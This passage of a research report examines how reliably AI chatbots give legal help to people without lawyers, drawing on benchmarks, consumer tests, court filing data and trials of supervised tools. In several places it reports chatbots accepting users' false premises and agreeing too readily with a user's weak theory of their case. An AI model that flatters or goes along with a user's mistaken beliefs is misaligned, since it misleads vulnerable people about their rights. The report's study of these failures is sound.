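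The improvement was smaller when the right answer was missing. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct summary with one from another case and added the option "none of these". GPT-4o-mini still chose a wrong summary in 85.6% of those passages and Gemini in 37.8%. Claude Haiku 5.5, another recent model, did so in 81.1%, so a newer model isn't always better at rejecting wrong answers. All six models Demir tested were relatively cheap and had little or no time to reason, so the strongest models might do much better. A similar situation can arise when a person asks about an obscure point of eviction law, because there may be no case that says what she hopes.

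Invented citations have not declined steadily. Demir cites research by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson (2026), which covered eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that GPT-5.1 produced false citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Models seem to be more reliable about statutes than about cases. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law school graduate checked every law and precedent that several older models mentioned in their exam answers. The graduate found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, either because they did not exist or because the model misreported them, compared with 14.8% of the laws. If the same holds elsewhere, the tenant can put more trust in a chatbot's account of a deadline set by statute than in its list of supporting cases. But models can also do badly on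 statutes they have probably seen little text about, as the Saudi data protection questions described earlier show.

The newest results suggest that a recent model given the right legal text makes far fewer mistakes than 2024 chatbots did when answering from memory. Even so, GPT-5 made unsupported claims in 8% to 36% of its answers, depending on the search method and the questions, and the rates are much higher when a model has to recognise that no legal authority applies.

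### Mistaken premises and missed defences

Dahl and colleagues tested whether models would correct a user's false premise. They asked, for example, what year the Supreme Court overruled a case that it had never overruled. Most models often supplied a year. Llama 2 almost always rejected the premise, but partly because it tended to deny that real cases and judges existed. A test made up only of questions with false premises would therefore give a high score to a tool that rejected every premise, including true ones.

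The commercial tools that Magesh and colleagues tested did better on questions with false premises than on other kinds, though there were only 22 such questions. In Das and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims on the benchmark's 13 false-premise questions, but the two GPT-5 systems made them in 23% to 39% of answers on the expert's larger set. One benchmark question asked how the data protection regulation requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The regulation has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did.

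A chatbot can also accept a user's mistaken theory of the whole case, even after asking good questions. *DLawBench* (2026) tested models in simulated consultations, including one in which a worker complained about unpaid performance pay. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions and gathered 95% of the facts, but scored zero for resolving the legal issues. It accepted the worker's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without first checking whether any contract or policy entitled the worker to the performance pay. This is only one case, chosen to show a failure.

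A legal assistant may miss a defence because the user left out important facts. In a small experiment for *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students without legal training read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes, then described them from memory to a legal assistant. The law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the other students included 68.1%. The other students' accounts were almost as long, so they had included more of the less important details.

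*PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 low-scoring replies in simulated consultations with the Chinese public and found that models often failed to identify the evidence a legal claim required. A reply to the tenant might correctly explain the heating defence but never suggest getting her phone records, and she would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### A consumer test in Britain

Most of these studies used questions that researchers or lawyers had written to be difficult. In September 2025 the British consumer group Which? instead put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and the AI overviews that appear above Google's search results. An overview appeared for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers. Experts, including staff from the group's legal helpline, rated each answer for accuracy,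 relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether it gave suitable warnings.

| Tool | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71 |
| Google AI overviews | 70 |
| Gemini | 69 |
| Copilot | 68 |
| ChatGPT | 64 |
| Meta AI | 55 |

These scores combine five qualities and cover subjects other than law, so Perplexity's 71 doesn't mean that 29% of its answers were wrong. The individual mistakes are more informative. Google's overview and Meta AI answered a question about slow broadband by stating that users could leave any contract without a penalty, but customers have that right only if their provider has signed a voluntary code. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who did a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, the group's account for consumers, reports that the tools repeatedly failed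 to recognise that the law may differ between parts of the United Kingdom.

The testers also put a deliberate mistake in one question, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. Gemini, Perplexity and Meta AI corrected it, even though Meta AI had the lowest overall score. A general ranking therefore does not show which tool will correct a particular misunderstanding.

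Which? also surveyed 4,189 adults that month. About half used AI to search the web, and 47% of those users trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, compared with 65% of frequent users. Frequent use could teach people when a tool is reliable, or people who already trust it may use it more.

### Advice from a lawyer or a chatbot

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments that tested whose legal advice 288 people in Britain would act on. The researchers wrote 18 short problems about traffic, planning and property law, based on real questions from an online forum. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and so did British lawyers with expertise in those fields. Each participant read nine answers from the chatbot and nine from the lawyers, then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each.

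| Experiment | People | Chatbot's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49, significant |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12, not significant |
| 2, source hidden, new participants | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26, significant |

The second experiment found the same result with a smaller standardised effect, 0.37 (small to medium) compared with 0.55 in the first. Participants preferred the chatbot's advice when they didn't know where it came from, but they were willing to act on advice from both sources.

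The result for participants who knew the source may matter more, because chatbot users normally know they are using one. Participants who were told that a chatbot had written the advice rated it 7.42, slightly higher than those who were not told. Labelling the source seems mainly to have raised ratings of the lawyers' advice, although the evidence that it changed the gap between the two sources was weak.

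In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a chatbot or a lawyer had written each answer. Given a pair with one answer of each kind, their ratings would have identified the lawyer's 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was right, so the experiments can't show that people preferred worse answers. Some of the published examples suggest that they did. One user said that his father had been ticketed under a section of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". The chatbot repeated that name as if it were a real statute, while the lawyer worked out which Act the ticket was probably issued under. Another user wanted a metal fence, but the council had refused permission and insisted on timber. The chatbot advised him to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits usually needs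 no permission at all, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the user had followed the chatbot's advice, he would have given up his best argument, with no sign in the reply that it was missing.

It is not clear why participants preferred the chatbot. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, but harder to read on a standard measure. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may mistake complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, partly because they can be sued, while chatbots often sound overconfident. The comparison was somewhat artificial, since lawyers rarely advise in a single paragraph and real clients can ask questions.

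Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers are the most likely to prompt an error and the least likely to notice it, especially when the answer agrees with something they already believed. The experiments are consistent with the second part of that claim, but the evidence for the first is more mixed. In the civil code part of Das and colleagues' benchmark, the small Llama model with keyword search made unsupported claims in 80% of answers to questions designed for ordinary citizens and 26% of answers to questions designed for legal experts. With GPT-5, the rates were 3% for the citizens' questions and 12% for the experts'. The citizens' questions were short, clear and mostly factual, so the result shows that a better model can answer simple questions well, but not how GPT-5 would handle the tenant's message.

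### Friends, search engines and human experts

Supporters of early release can reply that the other sources a tenant might turn to, such as relatives, old forum posts and busy lawyers, also get the law wrong. This is a fair point, but it is hard to test because researchers have mostly measured chatbots' errors without asking these other sources the same questions.

The best comparison with people favours the models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a study by Salinas and co-authors in which 16 American law professors rated short answers to legal questions without knowing who had written them. The professors preferred the models' answers to their peers'. Their preference is better evidence of quality than that of Schneiders and colleagues' participants, because law professors can recognise errors that those participants could not. A preferred answer can still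 contain a serious mistake, so these ratings don't give an error rate. Few tenants can ask a law professor, and the help they could get without a model may be worse than the human answers in this study.

Search engines share some of the chatbots' faults. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to companies that charge high fees for help with a free government service. The group had earlier found advertisements for similarly overpriced visa services next to ordinary search results.

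Most people who use a chatbot for a legal problem also look elsewhere. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had faced a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it. Only 6% of those 233 had relied on the chatbot alone, and on average they used 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Of the chatbot users, 33.9% had consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of the others, though this doesn't prove that the chatbot took the solicitor's place. In a separate survey by Which?, 13% of AI search users said they often or always used AI search as a substitute for a legal professional.

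Consulting several sources protects a user only if the sources make different mistakes. In one of Demir's experiments, a different kind of model checked Gemini's choices, and the system accepted an answer only when the two agreed. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% of passages to 9.4%, but it also sent 12.7% of passages for human review even though a correct answer was available. Someone who gets different deadlines from two chatbots likewise has a useful warning that at least one may be wrong.

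Agreement between tools does not guarantee that an answer is right. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's overview all got the broadband code wrong, and every tool wrongly suggested that airlines owe compensation only when a delay is their fault. A passenger who asked two chatbots and then searched Google could have got the same wrong answer each time.

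## What has happened to people who relied on automated legal help

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many more Americans have sued in federal court without a lawyer, and chatbots have probably helped write a growing share of their complaints. These plaintiffs don't seem to win more often than earlier ones did, and some litigants have paid penalties for citing invented cases. Researchers know much less about people who follow a chatbot's advice outside court or use a chatbot to defend themselves, as a tenant might, because bad advice in those situations rarely leaves a record.

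### More plaintiffs without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of self-represented cases stayed near 11% for almost two decades, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of self-represented cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly constant, which suggests that many of the new plaintiffs would not otherwise have sued.

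Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896, so the surge is weak evidence about people in the tenant's position, who have to answer a lawsuit in a state court. The growth was concentrated in disputes where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit cases. The number of patent and securities cases hardly changed.

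To look for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it seems to raise few false alarms on legal prose. The flagged share then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Because the sample has only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could plausibly be between 13% and 24%. These figures don't measure the share of self-represented people who use chatbots, because the sample includes lawyers' complaints and under-represents those from people without lawyers.

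Shah and Levy do not claim that chatbots caused the surge. Everyone gained access to the same models at about the same time, so they could compare the new filings only with those of earlier years. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (Kim, 2026) reports that Vermont had more than 1,100 self-represented cases in 2024, compared with about 45 in a typical year before 2022. Kim also describes a popular Reddit post that explained how to sue over a delayed immigration application by drafting the papers with Microsoft Copilot, paying a lawyer $150 to polish them, and filing in Vermont. But the post dates from December 2024, too late to explain most of that year's cases. Shah and Levy attribute Vermont's rise partly to immigration litigants who chose that court strategically, and their national results hold when Vermont is excluded.

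### More work for the courts

Each filing, order and hearing notice adds an entry to the docket, the court's running record of a case. According to Shah and Levy, by the second quarter of 2025 the total number of entries from the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its average before AI. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have grown by roughly 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87). Entries per case also rose by 23% in cases with lawyers, perhaps because lawyers use similar tools.

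The extra activity has not yet made self-represented cases slower to finish. Their outcomes have not changed much either, at least among those that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The sides settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 because there are now far more cases. Some of the people who settled probably got something they would not have had without a chatbot. But court records seldom show the terms, so a settlement counted here could be a large payment or almost nothing.

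British employment tribunals report a similar strain. *Is it a good idea to use AI to bring a case*, a blog post by the law firm didlaw, cites a newspaper report on the minutes of a March 2026 meeting of tribunal presidents. Claims were up 39% in a year, which the minutes attributed to AI. Applications for interim relief, an emergency order that is very hard to win, had reportedly increased a hundredfold to 20 a month, which implies about one every five months before. The account is third-hand and includes no comparison that could separate the effect of AI from other causes of new claims.

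### Polished complaints that fail sooner

Shah and Levy's totals combine people who used chatbots with people who did not. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, tried to separate the two groups in 12,842 complaints filed by people representing themselves, mostly about civil rights or rights under other federal statutes. The study ranks each complaint from 0 to 1 on each of three features common in AI text: sentences of similar length, certain characteristic words, and a varied vocabulary. It flags complaints whose ranks add up to more than 2.25.

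This table compares flagged and unflagged complaints filed since ChatGPT's release. It leaves out complaints written on standard court forms, where AI text is harder to detect.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| First-time filers | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered, among finished cases | 47.8% | 39.0% |
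| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 3 of 47 | 28 of 333 |

"First-time" means only that the plaintiff's name had not appeared earlier in the sample. Even so, judging by the figures, a few habitual litigants are unlikely to have written most of the flagged complaints. There were too few wins to tell whether flagged complaints succeed less often.

The dismissal gap could arise even if chatbots did not damage anyone's case. Suppose that 75 of every 100 flagged complaints came from people who would have sued anyway, and that a chatbot made no difference to their chances. Judges would dismiss about 40 of those complaints at the unflagged rate. Suppose the other 25 came from people with weaker claims who would not have sued without a chatbot, and judges dismissed 21 of them. The total would be 61, which matches the study's figure. No one's case would have become weaker, and four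 people would have survived dismissal in lawsuits they would not otherwise have filed. The 21 whose complaints were dismissed would still have lost time and, unless the court waived it, a $405 filing fee.

Cohen-Sasson also considers two less comfortable explanations. Chatbots may add citations without supplying the specific facts that federal judges require in a complaint. They may also agree too readily with a user's view of the dispute, so that a weak claim seems worth filing. The study can't separate the three explanations. If the last one is right, the new plaintiffs would still have weaker cases, but the chatbot would be partly to blame for their decision to sue.

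Some of the gap may also come from timing. The flagged share rose steadily from 2023 to 2025, so flagged complaints are newer on average. The study could count only cases that had ended, and a recent case that has already ended is more likely to be one that a judge dismissed quickly. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by giving every case the same 180 days to finish. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending, but compares flagged and unflagged complaints without matching their filing dates.

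The two studies are compatible. About 17.5% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison were flagged, so a gap of 7.5 percentage points would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about 1.3 points. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in Shah and Levy's totals.

Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a filing fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, so the surge was not mainly among people who could not afford the fee. But average quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs grew by 54.7%, so if the waiver rates apply to the same group, the number of people with waivers still rose by about 30%.

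### Prisoners as a comparison group

Prisoners also sue in federal court, usually without a lawyer, but they have much less access to chatbots. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used them as the comparison group that the earlier studies lacked. In each of 89 federal districts, they estimated:

effect = change in self-represented share outside prison − change among prisoners

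By fiscal 2025, the share of non-prisoner cases in which people represented themselves had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases. The increase was 0.3 points in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024, a pattern that roughly follows the growth in ChatGPT's users.

The comparison rules out several other explanations, such as a new filing fee, a change in how clerks record cases or a backlog left by the pandemic, because these should affect both prisoners and other people in the same district. It can't rule out something that affected only people outside prison, such as a change in immigration policy or a wave of online guides to suing. The study also has no data on who used a chatbot.

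Prisoners are also an imperfect comparison group. Their self-represented share was already falling slightly before 2022, which narrowed the gap between the two groups, and adjusting for that trend reduces the estimate from 6.6 points to 5.7. Nationally, the share outside prison rose by only 5.2 points between 2022 and 2025, so some of the 6.6-point estimate probably reflects a fall among prisoners. About nine in ten prisoners already represented themselves, so a general trend towards self-representation had little room to appear among them. Zhang and colleagues partly address this by measuring odds instead of percentages, and still find a large increase. They leave the precise cause open. All three researchers work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI, though their court findings don't depend on those tests.

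The study makes it more likely that chatbots contributed to the surge, but it provides no evidence on whether the new plaintiffs benefited. It also reports that household spending on legal services, adjusted for inflation, was 12.1% above its earlier trend in 2025, which is some evidence that people have not abandoned lawyers on a large scale.

State courts may not have had the same surge. Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in state courts because the rules are simpler and more people already represent themselves. But Zhang and colleagues found no rise in California small claims, where lawyers are not allowed to appear. A plaintiff there starts a case with a one-page form, so a chatbot saves little work. An eviction defence may involve more writing, but the tenant doesn't decide whether the case begins.

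### Invented cases and 300-page arguments

Courts have penalised both lawyers and laypeople for citing cases that do not exist. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeals court dismissed the appeal of an employer who had represented himself, and ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs. Only two of the 24 cases in his brief were genuine. He told the court that he had paid an online consultant to write the brief and had not known that the consultant would use AI.

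Lawyers have paid larger penalties than laypeople. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports an order for $109,700 against a lawyer in Oregon. But a layperson's penalty may be harder to bear, and a layperson who submits false citations can also lose the judge's trust. McIlveen's *Grapple Law AI Claim Generators and What Respondent Solicitors Need to Know* describes an Irish employment case against Ryanair in which the tribunal called such citations an "abuse of process". McIlveen advises employers' lawyers to check every case that a self-represented claimant cites, and to warn claimants who behave unreasonably that they may have to pay costs.

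Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains the best-known tracker, the AI Hallucination Cases Database. By spring 2026 it listed more than 1,000 decisions worldwide, involving both lawyers and people representing themselves. It covers only cases in which someone noticed the problem and a court addressed it in a decision, so busy trial courts that rarely write opinions will seldom appear. The total also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings chatbots helped to write.

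A filing can also cause trouble without citing invented cases. Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure* lists *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others* (2026), an appeal to Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal after a lower tribunal had struck out a man's claim. He used ChatGPT to produce a 300-page skeleton argument, a document meant to outline a party's case briefly. At two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read it once. He produced it for the appeal, so it wasn't the reason the lower tribunal struck out his claim, but its length could easily have made any good points he had hard to find.

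A litigant in another British tribunal sent it four documents, totalling 47 pages, after it had decided what compensation to award. According to the Law Gazette, the judge thought AI had written them and found them repetitive and hard to understand in places. She would have preferred a single document in the litigant's own words.

Automated legal help can also create work and expense for opponents. A Minnesota man sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge, and a federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint in less than a month. TechSpot, summarising a New York Times report, says he returned three months later with help from ChatGPT and Claude and submitted a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings. The other side had to read them, and probably paid a lawyer to do so.

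### New York City's chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. When a housing specialist from a legal aid organisation tested the chatbot, it answered that a landlord could legally lock out a tenant.

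The city kept the chatbot online for almost two more years. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut it down, calling it unusable and citing its cost of about half a million dollars.

The journalists found these errors by asking test questions, so their reporting shows what advice the chatbot gave but not how many people followed it. Some of the people at greatest risk never used the chatbot. If a landlord had followed its answer on lockouts, the tenant would have been harmed and would have had no way of knowing that the advice came from a city website.

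### The benefits users report

Many users find chatbots helpful, and some judges agree. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she generally understands self-represented litigants' arguments better when they have used AI, although she has to watch for invented cases. People who used to mumble when she asked why they wanted a piece of evidence now rehearse with a chatbot and answer confidently. The Law Gazette reports that two of England's most senior judges have praised AI for helping people without lawyers formulate their claims.

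The survey by JUSTICE, the British charity, shows what people use chatbots for outside court. Of the users who had a recent legal dispute, 77 shared their conversations. Many wanted a complaint letter written or improved. One pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another had heard from a bailiff about council tax on a former home and wanted a script for the phone call. Several asked for reassurance. A chatbot can help with such requests even when its knowledge of the law is imperfect, though JUSTICE warns that training a model to be friendly may make it more likely to reinforce a user's false beliefs.

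These conversations are not a representative sample, because two-thirds of the chatbot users shared nothing and the rest chose what to share. The benefits are unevenly spread. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Men and people with jobs were also more likely to have used one.

Confidence can be a problem if it rests on bad advice. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told Kim about a plaintiff who had slipped in a store and demanded $700,000, far more than the case was worth. During settlement talks, the judge asked whether the figure had come from ChatGPT, explained why it was wrong and suggested a lower one. Someone negotiating with an insurer by email, without a judge, might reject a fair offer and never learn that it was fair.

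Cohen-Sasson points out that people may value having a court hear their complaint even if they lose, a benefit that win rates don't measure. This matters most to someone who could not previously have written a complaint at all, and less to the tenant, whose main interest is keeping her home.

### Harms that leave no record

Most legal problems never reach a judge. In England and Wales, courts, tribunals and other third parties resolve only about one dispute in 20, according to Legal Futures' *Fewer than one in ten people with legal problems see a lawyer*. If people also use chatbots for the other 19, courts will have no record of most of the results, good or bad.

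Even when a case does reach court, the file may not show that a chatbot played any part. Several things could go wrong for the tenant:

| What happens after she asks the chatbot | What remains on record |
|---|---|
| It gives her another state's deadline, and she responds too late | A default judgment like any other |
| It misses the heating defence, so she moves out | A closed case, or no case if she leaves before the landlord sues |
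| It overestimates her chances, and she rejects a good settlement | A judgment for the landlord |
| It invents a case, and she cites it | Possibly a written order and an entry in a tracker |

Only the last of these mistakes, the invented case, would normally count as a chatbot error, and it may be the least serious. A judge who spots it might ignore it and still rule on the heating defence, while a missed deadline could mean the tenant loses her apartment before anyone considers the defence. The trackers therefore give a distorted picture of which mistakes do the most damage.

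A person who suffers a loss because of a chatbot's answer might never learn that the answer caused it, as with other bad legal advice. An abandoned claim is even harder to detect. Suppose a worker asks about unpaid overtime and a chatbot wrongly answers that salaried staff can never claim it. The worker drops the matter, the employer keeps the money, and neither has any reason to report an error.

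People who suspect an error may have nowhere to complain. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* lists clear routes to complaint and redress among the weakest areas of consumer protection for these tools. Regulators often learn about bad services from complaints, so a low number of complaints about chatbots is poor evidence that they are safe.

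Good results go unrecorded too. If a chatbot had helped the tenant write to her landlord in November and he had repaired the heating, there would have been no lawsuit for a researcher to count. Court data therefore can't show whether chatbots have done more good than harm.

The organisations that introduce AI tools have done little to fill this gap in evidence. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) finds that the use of AI in the justice system is growing faster than independent evidence about its effects on the people the system serves. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* describes a report which found that, for many tools, claims about user satisfaction and better access were self-reported, unverified and published without the methods behind them.

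JUSTICE plans to interview some of its survey participants about what they did after using a chatbot and how their disputes ended. These interviews could identify people who unknowingly acted on bad advice, but only if a lawyer checks the advice against the facts of each dispute. To learn what those people would have done without a chatbot, researchers would also need to follow similar people who did not use one, starting when their problems arose.

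## Whether trained helpers make the tools safer

A trained helper who reads a chatbot's answer before the client does may notice a wrong deadline or a missing defence that the client would not. In trials in advice offices, AI tools made helpers more confident and, in one trial, more accurate. But none of these trials gave some clients the tool itself and others a helper who used it, so they can't show how many errors the helper removes. Some developers have instead built narrow tools for the public, with material that experts check in advance.

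### Trials with lawyers, advisers and caseworkers

In *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people, mostly from legal aid, up to two months' access to paid AI tools. At the end, 90% reported being more productive, although only a quarter reported a medium to high gain, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Chien and Kim also gave a randomly chosen group extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues, and that group did significantly better on a range of measures. The study is good evidence that support matters, but weaker evidence that the tools themselves raise productivity, because everyone in it got the tools.

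The participants managed the risks by keeping to safer tasks, such as summarising documents, doing preliminary research, writing first drafts and putting legal language into plain English. That was sensible, but their experience therefore provides little evidence of how well a lawyer would catch a mistake in advice about an eviction.

Caddy, an assistant for advice workers in England and Wales, has a more direct safeguard. The British government developed it with a group of local branches of Citizens Advice, a charity network that gives free advice on problems such as debt, benefits and housing. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the procedure:

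1. An adviser types in a question about a client's problem.
2. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor edits the draft and approves or rejects it.
4. The adviser explains the approved answer to the client, who never deals with Caddy directly.

In a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, usually within four minutes. The results cover more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as a control group to say they were confident in their advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The official summary, *Caddy*, presents the last figure as a rise in problems resolved, but the figure is based on what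 advisers believed at the time and could include clients whose benefit claims later failed.

Stanford Law School treats the 80% as the share of correct answers, which is right only if supervisors noticed every mistake. The rejected drafts at least show that supervisors didn't approve everything. Some drafts failed because the two websites didn't cover specialised debt or welfare problems. Others failed because the adviser's question was vague, which shows that even trained people leave out facts the tool needs.

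The strongest evidence on accuracy comes from a trial whose organisers knew the right answers. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, tested a chatbot made by Nava, an American company that builds public services and employs some of the researchers. They gave 125 caseworkers hypothetical questions about public benefits, based on real experiences. Seeing the chatbot's answers improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises the trial as showing that such chatbots help caseworkers, but adds the important condition that the chatbots are accurate.

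Chen and colleagues also ran a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. The pilot was too small to show whether the chatbot made their work less burdensome.

### Helpers who accept wrong answers

Koenecke and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the risks when lawyers use AI, and inability to assess the output as the risk when members of the public do. A helper therefore replaces one danger with another, and does not always make the tool safe. Courts have penalised lawyers for false citations, even though an invented case is one of the easiest errors for a lawyer to catch, since a search of a legal database would usually expose it.

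Penalties can't show how often helpers miss errors, because nobody counts the drafts that helpers corrected. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports a rate for health advice. Community health workers known as ASHAs followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers to routine questions and 58.7% of its incorrect ones. The questions covered topics the workers generally knew already, such as vaccination schedules. A friendly tone seemed to make the workers agree faster.

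Suppose a legal chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and a caseworker accepts them at the health workers' rates:

| | Chatbot's answers | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 762 | 138 |
| Wrong | 100 | 59 | 41 |

The caseworker would stop 41 wrong answers, but 59 would still reach clients, who might trust them more because a person had passed them on. The caseworker would also spend time replacing 138 correct answers. These rates come from another field and may not hold for lawyers. More experienced and better educated health workers seemed less likely to follow wrong advice. This supports Caddy's use of supervisors, though the researchers present it only as a descriptive pattern.

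Helpers may do better when they check a draft against something they have just heard. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots in which AI drafted more than 500 letters confirming what an adviser had told a client about their debts. Advisers judged over 45% ready to send unchanged, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who has just spoken to the client can spot a wrong creditor or a missing step without any research. But a high share of unchanged letters could mean that the drafts were good or that the advisers read them quickly. Finding out would require someone who had not seen the approved versions to compare a sample of the letters with the conversations.

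### Too few people to check every answer

Careful helpers are useful only to people who can reach them. Legal aid organisations in Boston turn away over 60% of requests (Glover, 2025, *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools*). Legal Aid of North Carolina has 200 attorneys for the whole state. Its chief innovation officer, Scheree Gilchrist, says in LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) that it will never be able to solve the crisis with lawyers alone.

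Checking answers would take only a small part of the time needed. At Caddy's four minutes, one checked answer for each of the 1.8 million people whom American legal aid turns away every year would take 120,000 hours, the work of about 67 people at 1,800 hours a year. The supervisors' share would be smaller, because the four minutes include drafting. But most people have more than one question. Someone also has to interview the client, as the tenant's message shows, and explain the answer, and legal aid can't afford those conversations.

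Citizens Advice had this problem on a smaller scale when advisers had to wait for supervisors to approve Caddy's drafts. It has considered letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves. It also hopes to build a bank of fully vetted answers that could go out without review, perhaps straight to the public. More than 40 local offices now use Caddy and over 70 are waiting, according to the government's *Building better frontline services*. The same page describes human checks "when needed", which is looser than the original rule that a supervisor must review every answer. It also gives a 90% approval rating from advisers, but this seems to measure how much they like Caddy, so it doesn't show a rise from the 80% of drafts that needed no revision.

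Chien and Kim think that equipping lawyers with AI would expand legal aid only marginally, while tools that legal aid lawyers direct could expand it dramatically.

### Checking the content once

Beagle+ is a public chatbot in British Columbia made by People's Law School, a charity that explains the law to the public. People's Law School's *Beagle+* explains that volunteer lawyers review the charity's web pages for accuracy, the charity regularly copies the pages into a searchable database, and a model answers each question from the passages that best match it. When a lawyer corrects a page, the correction therefore carries over to every later answer drawn from it. Keeping to one province also makes it harder for the model to give a user a deadline that applies somewhere else.

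The charity tested seven versions in autumn 2023 on 42 difficult questions from real people. Its websites did not answer 17 of the questions, although they covered the general topic of nine of those, so the test also showed what the chatbot would do when its sources ran out. Three lawyers reviewed the replies. People’s Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) gives the results, including these for four of the versions:

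| Model and instructions | Safe | Unsafe or very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first instructions | 35 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4, first instructions | 37 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-4, second instructions | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, third instructions | 41 | 1 | 25 |

A reply counted as safe if it was legally accurate on anything that could affect a person's rights or next steps. Safe replies were not necessarily very valuable. In the table, the third version was as safe as the last, but the lawyers thought only one of its replies was very valuable. The last version used a newer model, and its instructions asked for links and plainer language.

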